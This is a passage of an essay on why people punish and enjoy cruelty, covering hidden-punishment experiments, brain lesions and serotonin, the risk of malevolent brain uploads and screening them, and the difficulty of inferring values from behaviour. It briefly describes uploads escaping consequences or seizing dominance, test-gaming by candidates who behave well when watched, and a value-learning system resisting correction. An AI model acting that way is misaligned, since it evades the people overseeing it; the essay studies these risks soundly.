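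A brain-imaging experiment seemed to show that people enjoy punishing cheats. In *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), de Quervain and colleagues gave pairs of men ten units of money each. The first man could send his ten to the second. If he did, the experimenters quadrupled the gift, so the second man had 50 and could return 25 or keep everything. If he kept everything, the first man had a minute to decide on a punishment while a scanner recorded his brain activity. In one version, each unit the first man spent on punishment took two from the cheat. In another, punishing the cheat cost the first man nothing. In a third, the punishment was symbolic and neither man lost money.

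The dorsal striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards, was more active when the punishment took the cheat's money than when it was symbolic. Men with more activity there also spent more on punishing. The scans don't show that the men felt pleasure, let alone pleasure in another man's suffering, though many people have taken them as proof that revenge is sweet. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) gives two reasons to doubt that interpretation. The region also responds to rewards that people expect much later, so the men might have been looking forward to the benefits of teaching a cheat a lesson. It is sometimes involved in processing unpleasant outcomes too.

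Crockett and colleagues designed their own experiment to remove deterrence altogether. In Zurich, 111 men played the punisher in 54 games, each with different partners. In each game, the punisher and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a number between two and six, and the trustee decided whether to return half of it, a quarter or none. He made this decision about the punisher's money in some games and the bystander's in others, and a computer decided the rest. The punisher then received another five francs, and each franc he spent on punishment took two from the trustee.

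In the "open" games, the trustee would receive a message about the punishment. In the "hidden" games, he would never learn of it, and he couldn't work it out from his final payment because he didn't know how much money he had originally received. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing they understood this.

In the hidden games, the men spent more on punishing trustees who had returned nothing than on punishing fair ones. They did so both as victims and as onlookers, though victims punished more, and the result for onlookers' spending narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance (p = .052). A desire to deter does not explain the extra punishment, because a trustee cannot learn from a punishment he never hears about. Envy and a dislike of unequal pay do not fully explain it either, because the men punished less when a computer had made the same unfair decision on the trustee's behalf.

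They also punished more in the open games, so they placed some value on the trustee knowing. *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* reports a later experiment by Nockur and colleagues, modelled on this one, in which people punished most when the punishment was hidden. The results conflict on how much people value sending a message, but in both experiments people paid to punish without sending one.

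The men's explanations were a poor guide to what they did. Afterwards, they rated retribution at only 1.75 out of 5 as a motive and deterrence at 3.06. Men who gave deterrence a higher rating tended to increase their spending more between the hidden games and the open ones (a correlation of .42). But their ratings of retribution were unrelated to how much they spent on hidden punishment of trustees who had chosen to cheat (.02). A system that learned values by asking these men would have concluded that they hardly cared about retribution, while one that watched what they paid for would have concluded that they did.

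### Punishing people who cooperate

Fehr and Gächter's results make punishment look useful, though unkind. Punishment looked worse in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, for which Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world. Their 1,120 participants were mostly students. The payoffs were the same, but each group of four stayed together for ten rounds.

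Players punished free riders in every city. In some cities they also punished people who had invested as much as the punisher had, or more, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Nottingham and common in Athens and Muscat. In some places it was so common that the opportunity to punish did not increase cooperation. It was more frequent in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation.

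Some of this was probably revenge. A free rider who had lost money in one round might have guessed that a generous player was responsible and retaliated in the next. His motive could have been retributive even though his victim had done what most people would call the right thing. But revenge cannot explain every case. In Zurich, where nobody met the same partner twice, a few men paid to punish trustees who had returned a full half of the money. They spent as much on this in the hidden games as in the open ones, which suggested to Crockett and colleagues that the men wanted to do damage rather than communicate.

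These results complicate the idea of a shared human wish to see wrongdoers punished, because even if everyone had that wish, people would disagree about who the wrongdoers were. A system that learned whom to punish by watching these games would learn to punish rather different people in Boston than in Muscat.

### Making offenders suffer or making them understand

*Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* (Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues, 2013) found that people punished offenders even when the offenders would not know about the punishment. In almost all earlier experiments, the offender would know, so people might have been punishing in order to tell him something. If a victim mainly wants the offender to understand that what he did was wrong, pain may only be a way of getting his attention. The 2013 results, like those of the hidden games in Zurich, support retribution instead.

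The evidence for the other view comes mainly from studies of what satisfies people after a punishment. In *What Gives Victims Satisfaction When They Seek Revenge?* (2011), Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt tested whether victims want the offender to suffer about as much as they did or to understand why he is suffering. The results favoured the second explanation. PsyPost's *Victims want to change not just punish offenders* describes a follow-up by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, who found that punishment was satisfying if the offender responded to the message behind it.

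An offender's suffering and his understanding that he did wrong may be partly interchangeable in satisfying people's desire to punish him. In *A Painful Message* (2022), Aharoni, Simpson and colleagues gave 514 American adults summaries of a theft or an aggravated robbery, and varied whether the offender had suffered from his punishment and whether he understood that he had done wrong. People were more satisfied with the sentence, and less punitive, if either was true, but they were no more satisfied if both were. So a sincere apology might satisfy many people as much as suffering does, but they would still want an unrepentant offender to suffer.

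Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It’s Not about the Money. It’s about Sending a Message!*, distinguish three things a punisher might care about: how much money the offender has, how he feels, and what he believes about why he was punished. In their first study, 194 people imagined that a partner had given them 85% of the work on a shared job for the same pay. The partner was about to get a surprise bonus of one dollar, which the participants could reduce. They could also send the partner a message, which ranged from mentioning only the bonus to saying that the participant had cut it because the partner was unfair.

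Of these people, 87% reduced the bonus. The average reduction was 76 cents, counting those who left it alone. Among those who reduced it, 63% chose a message that explained why. But among people who took the whole dollar, 23% sent no message. One wrote that the partner did not deserve an explanation. Another said the partner did not deserve the bonus, but that keeping quiet about it would be less malicious.

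In a larger experiment with 1,959 people, some would accept a milder punishment if they could tell the offender the reason for it. Deterrence did not explain this. Molnar and colleagues also report very little evidence that people wanted merely to inflict suffering.

That seems to contradict the Zurich experiment, but the two research groups use "retributive" differently. Crockett and colleagues apply it to a secret fine. For Molnar and colleagues, a retributive punisher cares about how the offender feels, and an offender who never learns of a fine feels nothing because of it. The men in Zurich may have wanted cheats not to profit from cheating, much as someone might want a thief to lose the loot without wanting him to be in pain. The games are convincing evidence that people will pay to make a wrongdoer worse off when this benefits nobody, but weaker evidence that people want him to suffer.

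Some people may punish partly to look good. Neuroscience News' *People Hurt Other People to Signal Their Own Goodness* reports a study in which offering people a bonus for punishing unfair behaviour towards others nearly halved their willingness to do it. This may be because payment makes punishing look less virtuous. Consistent with this, people became willing again when the researchers told them that paid punishment still signalled virtue. Someone with this motive might lose interest in punishing if nobody admired it.

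### Revenge and relief

In *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015), the psychologist Michael McCullough argues that the purpose of revenge is deterrence, and he hopes that once people understand this, they can build institutions that satisfy the urge in other ways. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) studied why people punish on behalf of others, and they conclude that the human tendency to punish evolved to defend the punisher's own interests. When people in their experiments did not know how someone would treat them personally, they inferred from that person's mistreatment of others that they might be mistreated too, and this inference predicted whether they punished. When they did know how the person treated them, that mattered more.

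People can want revenge without calculating its benefits, just as a hungry person usually wants dinner without thinking about survival. Vengefulness could have evolved because it discouraged attacks, but the vengeful person simply wants the attacker to suffer. A faithful brain copy would still have that desire in a setting where revenge protected nobody.

People also expect revenge to make them feel better, but they may be wrong. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert had students play an investment game in which one player encouraged the others to cooperate and then cheated them. Only some of the students were given the chance to punish the cheat. Other students, who only imagined the situation, predicted that punishing would improve their mood. But the students who punished the cheat felt worse than those who couldn't, and kept thinking about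 the cheat after the others had moved on.

The result resembles the bad mood that followed aggression in sadistic people, but it may not apply to all revenge. McCullough writes that revenge that reaches its target can be exhilarating. The difference may arise because punishing an anonymous cheat who never admits fault gives little satisfaction, as the studies of understanding suggest. Someone who wanted revenge only for relief might give it up on learning that it would bring none, but someone who believed the cheat deserved punishment could accept feeling worse for the sake of justice.

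### Does retribution have a ceiling?

In theory, retribution has a limit that sadism lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of retributive justice includes a ban on punishing the innocent and on punishing wrongdoers disproportionately. Someone who accepted this would want a thief to suffer but would object if he suffered more than the theft warranted, while a sadist would have no such reason to object.

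But proportionality is better for ranking punishments than for setting their size. It implies that murder deserves more punishment than theft, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whether theft deserves a week in jail or ten years. It also doesn't settle what to do when a crime is so bad that a proportionate sentence would be longer than any human life.

Courts sometimes impose sentences too long for anyone to serve. One court gave 90 consecutive life sentences to a gunman who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas. *Punishment after Life* (Aharoni, Nahmias and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary people attach any value to the years of a sentence that fall after the offender's death. In one experiment, 130 students sentenced a 50-year-old man who had tried to murder two children. Some of them could choose only sentences that would make him eligible for release between the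 ages of 110 and 150. When they learned of mitigating facts, such as a brain injury, they shortened these sentences in the same way that others shortened ordinary ones. In two further experiments, including one with a nationally representative sample of 182 Americans, people supported allowing consecutive life sentences even when the policy would cost money.

Aharoni and colleagues think people apply a simple rule that worse crimes get longer sentences, without checking whether the extra years can have any effect. The votes could also express grief or respect for each victim rather than a desire for centuries of suffering. But the rule has no upper limit. Death now limits how long a person can be punished, but it would not necessarily limit the punishment of a digital mind.

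The belief that some people will suffer in hell forever removes any limit on punishment. A person can do only a finite amount of wrong in a lifetime, so endless punishment looks disproportionate. Some theologians have answered that a sin against an infinitely great God is infinitely serious, which would make endless punishment proportionate.

Belief in hell is common. Gallup found in 2023 that 59% of American adults believed in it, and the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24 found that 55% did. In Britain, about a quarter of adults said they did in a survey that King's College London published in 2023. Some of these people don't think hell is eternal, and some think of it as separation from God rather than torment.

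Believing in hell is also different from wanting it to exist. A mother may believe in hell and pray that her son will not go there. Other believers approve of hell. Thomas Aquinas held that the blessed in heaven would rejoice at the punishment of the damned, though he said their joy would be in God's justice and their own deliverance, not in the suffering itself. Pollsters who ask only whether hell exists cannot distinguish him from the mother. To find out how many people want anyone to suffer forever, they would have to ask believers whether they would abolish hell if they could.

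## What a brain copy would keep, and whose brain would be copied

Copying a vengeful person's brain would copy the vengefulness only if that trait depends on something the copy reproduces. The best evidence that it does comes from people whose behaviour changed after their brains changed. The most famous is Charles Whitman, who murdered 16 people after a tumour had grown in his brain. He may have killed for reasons unrelated to the tumour, so neurologists have looked for patterns across many patients.

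### Damage that releases aggression

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, examined 17 people who had begun to break the law after a tumour, an injury or other damage to part of the brain. The damage, or lesion, was in different places in different patients, so the researchers used scans of healthy people at rest to find regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at each damaged spot. By this measure, all the lesions belonged to a single network. The Harvard Gazette (2017) reports that healthy people use this network in moral decisions, but not for empathy or cognitive control. A second group of 23 cases, in which it was less certain that the damage came before the crimes, supported the finding.

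In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 61 patients who had become aggressive, angry or irritable after a lesion. In 47 patients, the damaged spots normally work with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the lower forehead. Miller and colleagues think these patients had lost some of their ability to restrain themselves. Of the 47, 25 had reportedly committed crimes. The other 14 patients had lesions resembling those that cause akinetic mutism, a condition in which patients hardly move or speak, so the researchers suspect that their motivation was disturbed.

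The patients who could no longer hold back may well have been acting on aggressive impulses that they had previously kept in check. A faithful copy of a brain would include both the impulses and the restraint. An imperfect copy might keep the anger but lose the restraint or the empathy, and so be far more dangerous than the person who agreed to the scan.

The fault could also lie in the connections between brain regions. Dolan (2025) describes a study of the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins the frontal and temporal lobes. Damage to it was more common in people who turned to crime after a brain lesion, especially violent crime. An emulation could contain every neuron and still have this fault if the tracing software lost track of long fibres between slices of tissue.

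Such failures would probably be uncommon, though, and a botched copy would more likely be confused or inert than murderous. Miller and colleagues found only 61 usable cases in two literature searches that returned more than 5,000 papers, many of them duplicates. Most people with brain damage never become criminals, and Michael Fox, one of Darby's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette that nobody yet knew how well the network predicts who will. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that doctors tend to publish a single case only when the lesion seems to explain the behaviour. *The origins of evil*, which reanalysed Darby's 17 cases using scans of people performing tasks, found only weak overlap between the networks of different lesions.

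### Serotonin and retaliation

A lesion affects one part of the brain, but an engineer's mistake in a brain copy could affect the whole brain. A wrong equation for one type of neuron, for instance, would be wrong everywhere that type occurs. The nearest equivalent in living people is a change in brain chemistry. Experimenters can lower a volunteer's serotonin for a few hours by depriving the body of tryptophan, the amino acid it uses to make serotonin. They can also boost serotonin's effects with drugs such as the antidepressant citalopram.

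Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who rejects a low offer is therefore paying to punish the person who made it. *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers* (Cerit, Schuur and colleagues, 2015) reports that people in earlier experiments rejected more unfair offers when their serotonin was low and fewer after a single dose of citalopram. Crockett and colleagues, who later ran the hidden-punishment games in Zurich, did some of this work. *Neural components of altruistic punishment* reports that lowering serotonin in their experiment also changed activity in the striatum, which contains the reward region that de Quervain and colleagues found active when men punished cheats.

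Serotonin seems to affect kindness as well as retaliation. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a study in which people behaved less selfishly in a version of the prisoner's dilemma after two weeks on citalopram. In another study, people with modestly reduced serotonin cooperated less.

Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021) tested retaliation more directly in *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity*, using the Hawk-Dove game, in which each player chooses an aggressive move (Hawk) or a peaceful one (Dove). Two Hawks do worse than any other pair, so a player who expects a Hawk would earn more by playing Dove. People with depleted serotonin were more inclined to play Hawk when they expected the other player to do so.

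Other experiments have not fitted this pattern. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* describes a similar game against computer-controlled opponents, in which depletion did not significantly increase aggressive choices. Cerit and colleagues gave 47 volunteers either tryptophan supplements or a placebo for six days and found no significant effect on how they responded to unfair offers. The small difference they saw was in the opposite direction to the one the pattern predicts. *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context* reports measurements from Parkinson's patients who played the ultimatum game while awake during brain surgery. The patients rejected more offers from people than from computers, but their dopamine, not their serotonin, was higher when they played against people. Serotonin followed the value of each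 offer, whoever made it.

Together, these experiments suggest that a sudden fall in serotonin can make some people quicker to retaliate. They don't show that serotonin controls how vengeful a person is in general, and none of them measured enjoyment of cruelty. But even a modest effect matters for emulation, because the most ambitious brain simulation so far, the mouse cortex in Tokyo, leaves out neuromodulators such as serotonin. Nobody knows whether a human emulation with the same omission would be vindictive, placid or unable to function. If engineers included serotonin, they would have to decide how much, and their choice might affect the upload's temper.

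Tests might not reveal a mistake in an emulation. Most of the recordings that engineers used to tune it would come from a calm volunteer in a laboratory, so the copy could match them all and still respond to an insult differently than the volunteer would.

### What changes once the copy is running

Even a perfect copy would soon live in very different circumstances from the original, and circumstances affect whether people act cruelly.

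The most obvious change is the loss of the body. An angry person's heart pounds and muscles tense, and the brain receives signals from both. Engineers would have to simulate these signals or leave them out. Losing them might make an upload calmer, or it might cause distress. No experiment on living people reproduces this loss closely enough to show which would happen.

Changes in speed are easier to reason about. Suppose that an upload ran a thousand times faster than a living brain (a long way off, since the simulated mouse cortex ran slower than a living one). A one-minute wait for a person's reply would feel like almost 17 hours. In some of the boredom experiments, people with little else to do became crueller when they lost nothing by it, so a bored upload might endanger anyone in its power. Its keepers could prevent most of the boredom by giving it company that ran at the same speed.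 Anger would be harder to manage. If the upload lost its temper at midnight, it would have what felt like eleven months to brood, act or calm down before anyone arrived at eight in the morning.

An upload might also be able to hurt others without consequences. It would have little reason to fear death if it had backups, or prison if it controlled the computers it ran on. This would matter a great deal if the person copied had refrained from cruelty out of fear, as Machiavellians often do, but not if they had refrained out of sympathy. An upload with nothing to fear might behave much like the sadistic students who turned up the noise once they knew that their opponent would not hit back.

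*3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, warns against assuming that uploads would be safe because they have human values. Stalin had human values too, but he did not share the interests of the people he ruled. Uploads could be faster than living people, duplicate themselves and improve their own abilities, and the essay's author expects whoever improved fastest to dominate everyone else, including the other uploads. Torture and thought control would also work better in a virtual world than in a physical one.

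The essay argues that a virtual palace full of virtual servants would probably not satisfy a virtual tyrant, because tyrants also want the admiration of their peers and the power to make other people obey. Dictators, it points out, almost never retire to enjoy their palaces. To keep uploads honest, it proposes a legal system run by an AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload.

If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, an upload might not understand its own brain well enough to begin runaway self-improvement. But it could still be copied or sped up, and a cruel person of ordinary intelligence could do a lot of harm with thousands of copies and plenty of time.

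### Editing an upload

One reader of the essay suggested that researchers with complete access to an emulated brain could monitor and change it until it was safer than any AI system built from scratch. The reader admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a humanlike mind, and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. Another reader thought that the authorities could simply switch off troublesome uploads or copy them less often.

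Nobody can edit out sadism at present, because nobody knows where in the brain to look for it. Emulation might let researchers find out. A neuroscientist who stimulates part of a living brain can never return it to exactly its earlier state. With an upload, researchers could load the same saved state a thousand times, make one small change each time, and see which changes made the upload lose interest in hurting people. They would also have to check that it had not lost something else, since an edit that removed all aggression could leave someone unable to defend a friend.

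Who edits an upload would matter as much as how the editing is done. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who study how to prevent extreme suffering, worry about a similar danger with genetic selection: a regime could label rebelliousness an "antisocial tendency" and select against it. A regime that edited uploads could do this within hours rather than generations. Uploads that edited themselves would not necessarily become kinder. Fred could have the hatred he wanted to be rid of removed, but someone who was proud of his ruthlessness could remove the last of his guilt.

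### Who would be copied first

Editing would matter less if the first people uploaded were already kind, which is why Althaus and Baumann consider the choice of brains so important. They call people "malevolent" if at least some of the dark traits are highly elevated in them, and their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and the hangings filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

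The first uploads would probably have great influence over the society that followed, so Althaus and Baumann think a single malevolent person among them could be disastrous. They also see an opportunity to choose a society's founding members by temperament, which no human society has been able to do. Careful screening could make uploads less malevolent on average than living people. But they acknowledge that competition could favour malevolent uploads later, even if there were none at the start.

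Without screening, the first people uploaded would be whoever volunteered. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people with more psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian traits find uploading more appealing. In the study, 1,007 English-speaking adults completed a questionnaire on these traits, then read a story about a neuroscientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one at a time and copy their activity to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated how moral, acceptable and appealing his decision was.

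Approval correlated at .18 with Machiavellianism and .15 with psychopathy, but not with narcissism (−.01). These correlations are weak, with Machiavellianism accounting for only about 3% of the differences in approval. Disgust at sexual matters predicted approval better, and people who were more easily disgusted approved less (−.32).

The researchers had predicted that psychopathy would matter most. In their planned analysis it had a weak link with approval, which disappeared when they simplified the statistical model. They found the stronger link with Machiavellianism only after substituting it for psychopathy, so that result needs repeating. To explain it, they suggest that psychopathy involves impulsiveness and a desire for immediate rewards, whereas a Machiavellian might plan for power that uploading would bring much later.

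Approving of Henry's choice in a story is also very different from volunteering to have a machine take one's own brain apart, which nobody asked participants to do. Henry experiments on himself because getting permission for human trials would take too long, so Machiavellian participants may have approved of him for ignoring inconvenient rules, whatever they thought of uploading. The questionnaire also did not measure sadism, so the study does not show whether people who enjoy cruelty would be keen to upload themselves.

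### A small bias and a small group

Even a weak correlation can have a large effect among the few people at the extremes. Suppose the correlation of .18 applied to volunteering as well as approval, Machiavellianism and willingness to volunteer both followed a bell curve, and one person in a hundred would volunteer. People in the top 1% for Machiavellianism would then be about three times as likely to volunteer as everyone else. The first assumption may well be false, but the calculation shows that a threefold difference is not far-fetched.

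Suppose, again purely for illustration, that 1% of people are malevolent and that they are three times as likely as other people to become uploads. The general population would have one malevolent person for every 99 others. Uploads would have three for every 99, so 3/102 of them, or about 2.9%, would be malevolent.

Even a low rate of malevolence could matter, because the first group of uploads might be small and very influential. If engineers chose 20 founders at random from the general population, the chance of at least one malevolent founder would be 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18%. If they chose 20 at random from the biased group of volunteers, it would be 1 − (1 − 0.0294)<sup>20</sup>, or 45%.

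Suppose one of the 20 founders is malevolent and engineers make 50,000 copies of each founder. Copies of the malevolent founder would then make up 5% of the new society's million members, compared with the 1% of living people who are malevolent. If he is also ambitious and good at his job, employers might order ten times as many copies of him as of anyone else. His copies would then make up just over a third of the population.

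Copying makes extreme outcomes more likely, though it does not raise the malevolent share on average, because kind founders are copied too. If the engineers copied only one volunteer, there would be a 3% chance that every member of the new society was malevolent and a 97% chance that none was. Malevolent copies of one person might also find it easier to conspire, because they would begin with the same memories and enemies. In an ordinary population, malevolent people are usually strangers with different aims and little reason to trust each other.

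### Does power select for cruelty?

The first people uploaded could be the heads of the companies or governments that controlled the technology, rather than ordinary volunteers. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, partly because narcissists and Machiavellians tend to crave power and partly because their traits may help them get it. They cite expert ratings in which politicians with autocratic tendencies score well above the average politician on dark traits.

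Althaus and Baumann caution that the experts may be biased, and that historians may notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also mention Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev as autocrats who seem to have been relatively benevolent.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, is more sceptical. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) accepts that there is some correlation between being evil and rising to the top of an autocracy, but argues that most of the selection must be for competence. Getting from 140 million Russians to one president takes about 27 successive halvings of the pool of candidates. Habryka guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, and picking out the worst tenth of a population takes only a little over three halvings. On this view, nearly all the other halvings selected for political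 skill and other things that help a person win power.

Habryka also thinks that people misread what leaders do. A dictator who depends on a small circle of supporters has to bribe allies and crush rivals to survive, whatever he would prefer. People also tend to believe the worst of enemy leaders, and Habryka suspects that many stories about their cruelty began as propaganda. He puts the chance that Putin actively wants people to suffer, as opposed to hating particular enemies, at about 3%. Most of his essay is about what such a man would want after long reflection, rather than what he would be like on the day of the scan.

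Several readers objected to his account of selection. Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on Habryka's essay, argued that powerful people are selected above all for callousness, and that many people enjoy having power over others for its own sake. Another commenter described how callous people could end up in power without anybody choosing cruel leaders. Anyone with a lot of power will sometimes hurt people or fail to help them. That prospect distresses most people and may put them off seeking power, while people who don't mind it have one less reason to avoid power.

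A third objection was that nobody can separate the competence from the cruelty. Stalin stayed in power because his paranoia led him to stop rivals from organizing against him. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask how much of his rise was due to skill and how much to ruthlessness.

Another commenter agreed that a leader consumed by hatred could not function well enough to gain power, but argued that he could indulge his hatred once he had it. Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal after they had removed the checks on their power. An upload with backups and its own computers might face fewer checks than they did, so the behaviour of a politician who still has rivals may be a poor guide to how his copy would behave.

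Even if Habryka is right that competence accounts for most of the selection, the danger to a small group of uploads would still be considerable. The dispute over Putin is about one man's character, but a group is in danger if any of its members is malevolent. The threefold odds in the earlier illustration require very little selection for malevolence. A process that kept every malevolent candidate and rejected two thirds of the others would produce those odds, using fewer than two of the 27 halvings. The chance of at least one malevolent person among 20 founders would still rise from 18% to 45%.

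### Tests that a liar could pass

Screeners could not rely on the usual questionnaires or on interviews, because both are easy to fake. Clinical diagnoses are not much better. Althaus and Baumann point out that doctors usually diagnose people only after they have committed a crime or sought help. A malevolent person with good self-control does neither, and so would usually go undiagnosed.

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the best-known measure of psychopathy, has 20 items in two groups. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Somebody who scores high on both gets a higher total than somebody who scores high only on the first. But Althaus and Baumann think the lower scorer is probably more dangerous, because a patient manipulator is more likely to gain power than one who keeps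 losing his temper.

Testers could instead interview the candidate's former colleagues and friends. Fooling all of them would be harder than fooling a questionnaire, though a skilled manipulator might have charmed some and could bribe others. Governments already do something similar before granting top-secret clearance, when investigators interview former spouses and neighbours and review psychiatric records. Few people would put up with this for an ordinary job, but more might for a place among the first uploads.

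Brain scans might be harder to fake. A scanner could in principle show whether a person feels pleasure at seeing someone in pain. But researchers would have to develop the test on people they already knew to be malevolent, and most of those would be criminals who had been caught. A test that worked on them might miss people clever enough to avoid arrest.

As a rough estimate, suppose a test screened the volunteers from the earlier illustration, of whom 2.9% are malevolent, and that it caught 90% of the malevolent ones and wrongly rejected 5% of the rest. About 0.3% of those who passed would be malevolent, and the chance of having at least one among 20 founders would fall from 45% to 6%. If skilled liars could beat the test, so that it caught only 30% of malevolent volunteers, the chance would still be 36%. The wrongful rejections would be unfair to the people concerned but would hardly affect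 safety, since a project that needs only 20 founders can turn away many decent people. A test that the most dangerous candidates know how to pass would be a much bigger problem for the project than a strict one.

Testers could also be corrupt. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could falsely declare its opponents psychopaths. A false diagnosis could also be used to keep rivals out of the first group of uploads.

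Emulation would allow a new kind of test. Engineers could put a copy of a candidate through hundreds of situations in which it had someone at its mercy, restoring it to its original state after each one so that it didn't remember the earlier tests. A person can fake kindness for an afternoon, but might not manage it in every situation, particularly if some seemed to last for years. A candidate who knew about the procedure in advance could still suspect that any tempting situation was a test and behave well in all of them. The engineers would also have to create a malevolent upload to catch it, and most of the copies they deceived and provoked would be of people who weren't malevolent.

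## What a system picks up when it learns values from people

An upload would inherit the motives of the person it was copied from, whether or not anyone understood them, but a system that learns by watching people has to infer their motives. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that a learner could know everything a person would ever do and still not know what that person wants.

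They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour. It contains the person's powers of reasoning, but also every bias, lapse and fit of temper. The person's behaviour, π, is what the planner produces from the reward function:

p(R) = π

The learner sees only π. Recovering R from it is a little like trying to name two numbers when you know only their product.

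Programmers usually handle this by assuming that people choose well apart from random mistakes. But many human mistakes are systematic. If a man loses his temper every Friday and regrets it every Saturday, a system that relied on this assumption would infer that he likes losing his temper.

### One fine, three explanations

Suppose Marta pays 10 euros to make a man who cheated her lose 30, the same ratio as in Fehr and Gächter's punishment game. At least three combinations of reward and planner would lead her to do it.

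| Explanation | What Marta values | How she chooses | What a system serving her should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Her own money, and the cheat's loss | Sensibly | Look for cheaper ways to make him lose money |
| Anger | Only her own money | Sensibly, except that she lashes out when angry | Delay the payment until she calms down |
| Deterrence | Only her own money, now and later | Sensibly, with an eye to the future | Make sure that cheats hear about the fine |

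If Marta's motive is retribution, she must value each euro the cheat loses at more than a third of a euro, or the 30-euro fine would not be worth the 10 euros it costs her. At half a euro, the fine is worth 15 euros to her. If the system found a way to take 3,000 euros from the cheat for the same 10, it would do so under this reward function, even though a single 30-euro fine doesn't show where Marta would want to stop.

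If Marta was merely angry, she wasted 10 euros, and a good assistant would help her avoid doing it again. If she wanted to deter cheats, the fine may have been worth the money. Suppose she would lose 50 euros if someone cheated her again, and the fine cuts the chance of this from 60% to 30%. The fine then saves her 15 euros on average, which is more than the 10 she spent. A system that mistook her motive for retribution might go on fining cheats in secret, which would cost her money and hurt people without deterring anyone.

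Observing more behaviour does not by itself settle what people value, because the same behaviour can fit different reward functions. The men in Zurich paid for punishments that the cheat would never discover, which is hard to explain as an attempt at deterrence. But they may have cared only about deterrence and followed a habit of punishing cheats, which works well in ordinary life and misfires in a laboratory. That explanation keeps the reward function and changes the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and simply produces the behaviour. Marta's behaviour could even fit a desire for the cheat to prosper, if she were hopeless at helping him.

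The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes a comparison with physics, where a physicist can use either of two theories that make exactly the same predictions. Someone who only wanted to predict Marta's behaviour could likewise use any of the three explanations of her motives. But the choice matters for a system that is going to act on her behalf, because each explanation implies that it should do something different.

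### Why the simplest explanation does not win

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For any planner and reward that fit Marta, applying the planner to the reward reproduces her behaviour, so the pair must contain at least as much information as her behaviour does. The shortest program for any explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour.

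Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum. In one, Marta wants nothing and acts from fixed habits. In another, she always wants to do exactly what she is doing. In a third, she always wants to do the opposite and always fails. Each needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A system that accepted the second explanation would treat every cruel act and every blunder as a perfect expression of her values.

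A sensible explanation would be longer because it has to include how much anger affects Marta, how quickly the effect fades and which of her acts it explains. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to identify this as a bias and also account for why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

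Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If you flip the sign of every reward and make the planner seek the lowest score instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. The hypothesis that Marta wants cheats to suffer is therefore about as simple as the hypothesis that she wants them to flourish but always acts to prevent it.

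Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and they call the claim a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The argument about opposites is harder to avoid by changing the language, since it requires only a language that can express a minus sign briefly.

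People nonetheless judge each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and think an AI system would need some too.

### Assumptions that would settle it

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give several examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are that moral values matter more than tastes and that the system should discount a person's unconscious fears and prejudices.

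The assumption that morality outranks taste would count against a sadist's pleasure in cruelty, but it would strengthen Marta's wish to punish if she thinks of it as justice. Discounting fear and prejudice would not remove open hatred unless hatred were discounted too. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of such assumptions would be far too complex to write by hand, so programmers would have to add them by trial and error. Meanwhile, the system would have the wrong goals, and a powerful system might resist correction.

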